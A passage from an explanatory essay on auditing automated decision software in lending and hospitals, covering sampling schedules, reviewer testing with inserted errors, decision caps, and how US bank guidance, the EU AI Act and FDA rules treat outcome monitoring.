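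The plan works much less well when reviewers miss errors. If they recognise only half of them, *p* in the formula must be multiplied by 0.5. At an error rate of 1%, the share checked then falls from 39% to 16%, and the wrong decisions that get through rise from 61 to 92 per 10,000. Careless reviewing thus lowers the audit rate automatically, and the reduction appears to be due to the software's accuracy.

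False alarms delay the move to a lower audit rate. In Utah, about 3% of recommended renewals failed to satisfy either of two doctors. If each of those counted as an error, doctors would have to review about 68,000 renewals on average before they reached 250 acceptable ones in a row. If every disagreement by the first doctor counted, they would effectively never finish. A third person should therefore confirm an error before it resets the count, and reviewers need a definition of "wrong" that excludes cases where they would only have asked for another test. A shorter run is easier to complete but provides weaker evidence. At a 3% error rate, reviewers would complete a run of 50 after about 120 decisions and then drop to checking 5% of decisions, even though the software was still wrong 3% of the time.

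Dodge's plan also requires immediate results. It suits checks of a case file, which take minutes, but a lender needs a separate timetable for checking repayments.

The other difficulty is staffing. At 20 minutes each, full checks of 10,000 decisions a month take about 3,300 hours, or the work of about 20 full-time reviewers. An organisation that employs two can't find another 18 on the day an error appears. It could use a milder version of the plan, which returns to full checks only if a second error soon follows the first. It could also have the software make fewer decisions until the reviewers catch up.

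### What else a schedule needs

Dodge's plan raises the audit rate after an error. A schedule must also keep the rate from falling for bad reasons, such as the growing caseloads and reassuringly low error counts described earlier.

An audit should start with both a minimum share of decisions and a minimum number of checks, neither of which falls when volume does. The minimum share limits how many wrong decisions pass before reviewers catch the first, and the minimum number limits how long it takes to confirm that errors have become more common. Under Utah's 5% to 10% rate, the number of checks rises with volume, but in a month with 400 renewals the lower figure means only 20 checks. The range also lets Doctronic halve its checks without giving a reason. Before an organisation goes below either minimum, someone outside the operating team should calculate how large a fault the smaller sample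 could miss.

Some events should raise the audit rate before anyone finds an error. The most obvious is a software update, because earlier checks tested a different version. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors had judged some referrals too cautious. That change may be sensible, but the added renewals would be ones the old version declined to recommend, so they should go back to full review. The rate should also rise when the system starts handling a new group of patients or customers, when the number of approvals or alerts jumps, or when reviewers catch a smaller share of inserted errors.

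When an outcome takes a long time to appear, the check on it needs a calendar date, set when the software makes the decision. Otherwise, a check due in two years depends on someone remembering it.

The audit also needs reviewers whose hours managers can't move to casework, and a limit on decisions when they fall behind:

maximum decisions = checks that reviewers can complete ÷ minimum audit rate

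If reviewers can complete 500 checks a month and the minimum rate is 5%, the software can make at most 10,000 decisions a month. Because of this limit, a shortage of reviewers slows the business down that same month, which gives the manager a reason to fix it. Otherwise, the manager could let the audit shrink without visible consequences.

### A schedule for a lender

Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 applications a month, or about 2,300 a week, and approves half of them. About 2% of its decisions are wrong given the information in the file. Two full-time reviewers have 75 hours a week between them, enough to check 225 files at 20 minutes each.

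In a normal week, the lender's reviewers check a random 5% of decisions, or 115 files, without seeing the software's answer. They also get 8 files with known errors, which they can't tell from the rest. That leaves them time for about 100 more files, and the lender needs that spare time when something changes.

Suppose the developer then supplies a new version. The lender lets it decide 650 applications a week for three weeks, while the old version handles the others. Reviewers check 391 of the new version's 1,950 decisions, the number needed to have a good chance of noticing if errors have doubled. Including the ordinary checks of the old version and the inserted errors, they review about 221 files a week, which they can just manage. If they find 12 errors or fewer in the new version's decisions, it takes over. Otherwise, the lender goes back to the old version and looks for the cause.

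The reviewers can't see future defaults, so the lender also fixes the dates on which it will count them. For 5,000 loans issued in July 2026, with the predicted default rates used earlier, the calendar looks like this:

| Date | Age of loans | Defaults expected | Investigate at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2027 | 6 months | 25 | 35 |
| July 2027 | 12 months | 100 | 120 |
| January 2028 | 18 months | 200 | 228 |
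| July 2028 | 24 months | 300 | 334 |

With a new group of loans every month, limits at this level produce about one false alarm a year by chance, and more if the economy is unsteady. Each month the lender also approves 50 applicants chosen at random from just below the cutoff and follows them on the same dates.

With a minimum audit rate of 5%, the two reviewers can support about 4,340 automated decisions a week, so the business can almost double before it needs a third reviewer. If one of them leaves, the limit drops to 2,080, and loan officers have to decide about 220 applications a week by hand, which takes 73 hours at 20 minutes each. Having a trained officer do the 11 missing checks instead would take less than four hours, so the limit gives the business a strong reason to restore the audit.

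### A schedule for a hospital

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 stays a month and uses an alert for patients who are getting worse. At the rates in the Yale study, the alert would flag about 315 stays. The patient would deteriorate in 75 of those, and in another 63 that the alert missed.

Deaths and transfers to intensive care are already in the records, so a computer can compare every stay with its outcome by the next day. This comparison gets some cases wrong, such as a patient who avoided both outcomes because a nurse reached them in time. Each month, clinicians who don't work on the rapid response team therefore review a random 50 flagged stays and 100 unflagged ones. They see the record only up to a set moment and judge whether the patient needed urgent attention then. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 38 hours a month. The monthly minimum is 150 reviews or 5% of stays, whichever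 is larger, so a winter month with 4,000 stays requires 200 reviews.

A change in the monthly number of alerts can trigger an investigation quickly. With steady patient numbers, chance alone would take the count below 280 or above 350 only about once every two years. The University of Pennsylvania's mortality model flagged about a fifth fewer appointments after blood tests became less common. A similar fall here would leave about 254 alerts and trigger an investigation in the first month, well before enough deaths had accumulated to reveal the fault.

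When the vendor updates the software, the hospital runs the new version silently beside the old one for two weeks, or about 1,400 stays. If the two versions disagree on 60 stays, clinicians review those and a random 60 of the stays where they agree, to catch mistakes that both versions make. Reviewing all 120 takes about 30 hours.

Some outcomes take longer to appear, so on the first working day of each month, staff count deaths within 30 days of discharge among patients who went home two months earlier.

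A hospital can't limit decisions as a lender can. If it turns the alert off when reviews fall behind, about 75 patients a month who go on to deteriorate will lose a possible warning. The hospital should instead limit how far it relies on the software. If a month's reviews aren't finished by the middle of the next month, the alert stays on, but the hospital can't extend it to new wards or change its threshold. Nurses also go back to scoring unflagged patients by hand at fixed times, so that nobody assumes a patient is safe because there was no alert.

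### Cost and delay

The lender's schedule isn't very expensive. At $40 an hour, two reviewers cost about $13,000 a month. If 12% of the 50 randomly approved applicants default, and each default costs $3,000 while each repaid loan earns $300, those loans lose another $4,800. The total is about $1.78 per application. A fault that raised the default rate from 6% to 7% would cost about $165,000 for each month of lending, so finding it one month sooner would pay for nine months of the audit.

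The objection is stronger for cheap decisions. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes five minutes to review one, each check costs $12.50. Reviewing every renewal would cost about three times the fee, while reviewing 5% to 10% would add about $0.63 to $1.25 to the cost of each renewal. A company charging that little can't stay in phase one for long and has a strong reason to want fewer checks. Its request can still be granted, but its interest in the outcome is a reason for someone else to decide, as Utah's office does for the move to phase two.

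A limit on decisions can also harm the people who have to wait. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Nobody yet knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent, but a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because an audit is late is worse off. A schedule should name a fallback before the limit applies. Utah already has one, since its pharmacists can give an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation, usually for 30 days, if the drug isn't a controlled substance. A lender could have its loan officers handle urgent applications first.

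The limit also gives reviewers a new reason to hurry. If a backlog stops the business, the easiest way to clear it is to approve the remaining files unread. Inserted errors guard against this by showing when reviewers start missing more than usual. The lender's two reviewers see about 35 inserted errors a month. If they usually catch 28 but catch only 15 one month, that month's checks shouldn't count towards the minimum, however many they completed.

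## Whether outcome audits should be compulsory

Utah could set Doctronic's audit rate because the company needed the state's permission to operate. Most lenders and hospitals largely decide for themselves whether and how much to audit their software.

The case for a legal duty to audit outcomes depends on three claims: the people who pay for an audit mostly aren't the people harmed by a missed error, organisations that are free to drop an audit often will, and lawmakers can write the duty so that an inspector can tell whether an organisation has complied.

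### Who pays and who is harmed

Suppose a lender spends $2,000 checking 100 refused applications and finds two people it should have approved. It earns $300 on each loan, so it loses $1,400 on the audit. Without the loans, each applicant would have been unable to repair a car and would have lost $1,500 in wages. The audit produces $3,600 in benefits for $2,000, but a lender that considers only its own profit won't run it.

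One objection to compulsory audits is that firms already have good reasons to find their errors, because bad loans cost money and scandals drive customers away. This is convincing for bad approvals, since a lender that loses $3,000 on each default doesn't need a law to make it look for them. But a wrong refusal produces no visible loss, and an insurer saves money when nobody appeals a wrong denial.

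Reputational pressure works only if somebody finds out about the errors. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews became public because journalists obtained internal documents. Hospital staff care about their patients, but they may not know which ones the software missed. The first claim therefore seems right for refusals, denials and missed patients, but much weaker for loans that go bad.

### Whether firms keep audits they can drop

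The earlier evidence that workload pressure weakens checks came mostly from factories and accident investigations. US banks may soon provide a more direct test, because on 17 April 2026 their regulators replaced the guidance on checking models.

The old guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and separate review teams, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A week after the change, the law firm suggested that banks review policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence. It also said banks might reduce oversight of models they consider immaterial, including by monitoring them less often.

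This advice doesn't show that any bank has cut its checks, and some of the work banks drop may have been useless. Regulators could measure any cuts by asking banks how many outcome checks they ran on the same models before and after April 2026. If checks fell sharply on models that still make important decisions, the second claim would have much better support.

### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

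In its guidance, the OCC (2011) told banks to compare each model's forecasts with outcomes on an ongoing basis. For models with long forecast horizons, such as a score that predicts default within 24 months, it told banks to supplement this comparison with early-warning measures starting shortly after launch.

The old guidance also included two practices similar to the methods in earlier sections. When a bank adjusted a model, it was supposed to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. It was also supposed to record when staff overrode the model and track how those decisions turned out. If the overrides consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed revision.

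The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC and FDIC issued jointly with it, is shorter and leaves more to each bank:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes analysis | Ongoing, with back-testing and early-warning measures | Still part of validation, in a form that suits the model |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its data and its importance |
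| Staff overrides | Track reasons and results | No specific instruction |
| Banks covered | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, as appropriate | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Excluded |
| If a bank ignores the guidance | Examiners often treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for that |

The new guidance barely changes the definition of outcomes analysis, but it lists testing during a model's development as one possible form. A bank could therefore describe a pre-release test as outcomes analysis. The agencies also describe ongoing monitoring after release but set no minimum frequency for it.

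Orrick compares the new $30 billion size threshold with an earlier one of $1 billion. But the San Francisco Fed's copy of *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applies the guidance, "as appropriate", to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervises. The $1 billion figure probably comes from the FDIC's 2017 adoption of the guidance. The new version may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

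The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose controls for these systems through their general risk management. The new definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Software that refuses everyone below a certain income could therefore be outside the guidance, even though it can wrongly refuse just as many people as a statistical score can.

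The agencies promise not to criticize banks for non-compliance with the guidance, but in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism, though the guidance itself doesn't include that word. But an examiner trying to show that a model is unsafe may need outcome data that the bank chose not to collect.

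Neither version of the guidance deals well with wrongly refused applicants. In 2011 the OCC explained the need for validation by saying that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole", which leaves out the harm to applicants. A bank could have complied fully with the old guidance without looking for wrongful refusals.

### Why the agencies changed it

The agencies attribute the change to 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) also presents it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". According to Davis Polk (2026), examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and many considered it too prescriptive and unclear in important places.

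These complaints are most persuasive for small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the regulator had already clarified in 2025 that community banks didn't have to validate their models every year. The 2026 bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It is harder to see why a bank that decides a million applications a year needed relief from annual review.

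In April the agencies promised a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects opinions and creates no duties. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. It also cited unnamed sources who said examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. The FDIC later asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request mentions agentic AI but is separate from the promised request on model risk.

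On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Examiners may look more closely at uses with serious consequences, but the framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the framework places real-time credit decisions in the highest of four example risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of the framework concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do.

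The agencies are taking the same approach to software that banks buy. Their proposed new guidance on outside suppliers wouldn't set enforceable standards either, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and tell the provider about relevant problems. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

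This division of work makes sense because a hospital sees what happened to its patients, while the provider can combine results from many hospitals. But Article 72 sets no audit rate and doesn't explicitly require a comparison with outcomes. A provider could collect data on crashes, complaints and changes in the inputs, and argue that this was proportionate. An authority could disagree, since the Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but the text doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

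The Act treats software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except software that detects financial fraud. It also covers AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay matters less for devices, whose makers must already collect safety and performance data under EU device law.

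Two details could limit what the Act achieves. First, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but drift can make a system less accurate even if its design stays the same. Second, the general minimum for keeping a system's logs is six months, while a loan default may take 24 months to appear. Banks have to keep the logs with their other regulated records, which they may have to keep for longer. Other users could delete the record of a decision before the outcome is known, unless another law stops them.

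### US hospitals

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses its oversight of medical devices on the period before they go on sale. After that, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These reports depend on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely to happen if an alert never sounded.

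The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but it has no general rule requiring regular outcome audits for every AI device. In draft guidance in January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance. That September, it asked the public how to measure performance in real use. Conteh and colleagues describe another FDA policy, under which a manufacturer can get a plan for specified software changes approved in advance. Such a plan emphasises continued assessment, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to count the patients the software missed.

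Other federal bodies cover parts of the problem. One health technology office requires disclosures about prediction tools in certified health records systems, and the agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through payment and its conditions for taking part in the program. Some decision-support software falls outside the FDA's authority. Conteh and colleagues find that no single body is responsible for a system from its development to its everyday use. They also describe strict Californian laws that focus on disclosure, privacy and liability, but a patient can learn that software helped with her diagnosis without learning how often it is wrong.

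Accreditors could fill the gap, since hospitals depend on accreditation and inspectors already visit them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They recommended that hospitals test tools locally and monitor them afterwards, but following the guidance was not a condition of accreditation. In October 2026, Conteh and colleagues still listed monitoring after deployment as a regulatory gap and proposed making it mandatory.

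The rules differ in what they require and in what happens to those who ignore them:

| Rule | What it covers | Who must act | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Outcomes analysis and monitoring | Mainly large banks | The bank decides | None for ignoring the guidance alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collecting and analysing performance data | Providers | Throughout the system's life, with no set number of checks | Fines |
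| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring use and reporting problems | Organisations using the system | During use, with no set number of checks | Fines |
| FDA reporting rules | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Manufacturers and, in part, hospitals | After someone learns of an event | FDA enforcement |
| Joint Commission guidance, 2025 | Local testing and monitoring | Hospitals that choose to follow it | Varies with risk | None |

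Unlike Utah's contract with Doctronic, none of these rules sets a share of decisions to check. The EU's duty is vague, though breaching it carries serious penalties. The old US bank guidance was more specific but was officially only advice.

### Approving decisions or measuring outcomes

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions often want a person to approve each one. This can prevent harm before it happens, which an outcome audit can't do for the case it examines. It also makes someone answerable for the decision. But the two duties catch different failures:

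| Failure | A person approves each decision | The organisation measures outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| An extra zero in one applicant's income | Can stop the error if the reviewer reads the file | May never find it if the file isn't in the sample |
| A rule that is itself wrong | Misses it if reviewers follow the same rule | Finds it if auditors use independent facts |
| A patient who triggers no alert | Has nothing to approve | Finds it if staff follow every patient |
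| A slow rise in defaults | Each file still looks normal | Shows up in groups of loans of the same age |
| Refusal of someone who would have repaid | Can catch it if the file contains enough information | Misses it unless the lender approves some refused applicants |
| A reviewer who approves everything | Records show full compliance | Can find the resulting errors |

Michigan's fraud system gives a rough idea of how much human approval helps. The state later reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator had taken part, about half the rate for findings the computer made alone. The investigators may have handled different kinds of cases, but even if their involvement explains the whole difference, human approval that lets through so many wrong findings isn't a good substitute for checking outcomes.

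Approving every decision at ten minutes each also takes ten times as many hours as auditing 5% of them at 20 minutes each. An organisation under pressure can hurry the approvals and still appear to comply. The National Law Review reports that, under the OCC's framework, high-volume approvals may threaten effective oversight, and reviewers may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject a decision.

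A reviewer's approval is worth its cost when a mistake is hard to reverse and the reviewer can recognise it, as with a new prescription for a dangerous drug. For a small loan or a routine claim, measuring outcomes will usually find more errors for the same money. Where lawmakers require approval, they should also require a random audit of the approvals, because otherwise nobody will know whether the reviewers are catching errors.

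### A duty that an inspector can check

The usual objection to fixed rules is that organisations will satisfy them only on paper. An organisation could meet a duty to "monitor performance" with a monthly report that nobody reads. A more specific duty would require it to check a stated share of decisions and a stated minimum number, drawn at random from a complete list by someone outside the operating team. Reviewers would decide each case before seeing the software's answer. The organisation would have to keep the records until the outcomes were due and report any files it couldn't find.

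An inspector could test reviewers with little effort by inserting 20 known errors into the cases they review. Careful reviewers who recognise 80% of errors should catch about 16, while careless reviewers who recognise 20% should catch about 4. With a pass mark of 11, fewer than one careful team in 300 would fail, and an even smaller share of careless teams would pass.

A regulator that fines organisations for reporting high error rates gives them a reason to find fewer errors. It would be better for the regulator to penalise missing audits, incomplete lists and failure to act on serious findings. An organisation that finds a fault, reports it and corrects the affected cases should fare better than one that never checked for faults.

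A legal minimum can also become the normal amount of checking. A lender that voluntarily checks 10% of its decisions might cut this to 2% if the law requires only 2%. Regulators could reduce this risk by basing the minimum on how large a fault the audit must detect. A rare but deadly error would then require more checks than a small mistake in a loan.

Small hospitals have the strongest objection to compulsory audits. Suppose a hospital has 100 stays a month, and 4.6% of patients deteriorate, as in the Yale study. If its alert normally catches 54% of them, the hospital would need about 78 deteriorating patients for a good chance of noticing a fall to 40%. Seeing that many would take about 17 months. Extra staff wouldn't help much, because the hospital has too few patients.

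Thirty such hospitals together would have enough cases in under three weeks. A law could therefore require the vendor or a regional body to combine the results, and ask each small hospital only to send its scores and outcomes. This would divide the work much as the EU does, but the law would also state which comparison to make. An independent body should be able to see the same data, because the vendor benefits from a good result. Each hospital would still have to watch for local faults, such as a sudden fall in alerts, because one broken data feed would barely change an average across 30 sites.

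The number of people affected and the harm from a mistake would be a better basis than total assets for deciding which lenders must audit outcomes. An online lender with $2 billion in assets can refuse more people than a much larger bank that lends mainly to companies. The OCC's November framework already ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure.

A duty to audit outcomes shouldn't force lenders to make loans they expect to lose money on. A regulator could require blind reviews of refused applications and let lenders choose whether to approve some at random. The reviews wouldn't show who would have repaid, but they could find applicants whom the lender refused because of missing documents, wrong data or a misapplied rule.
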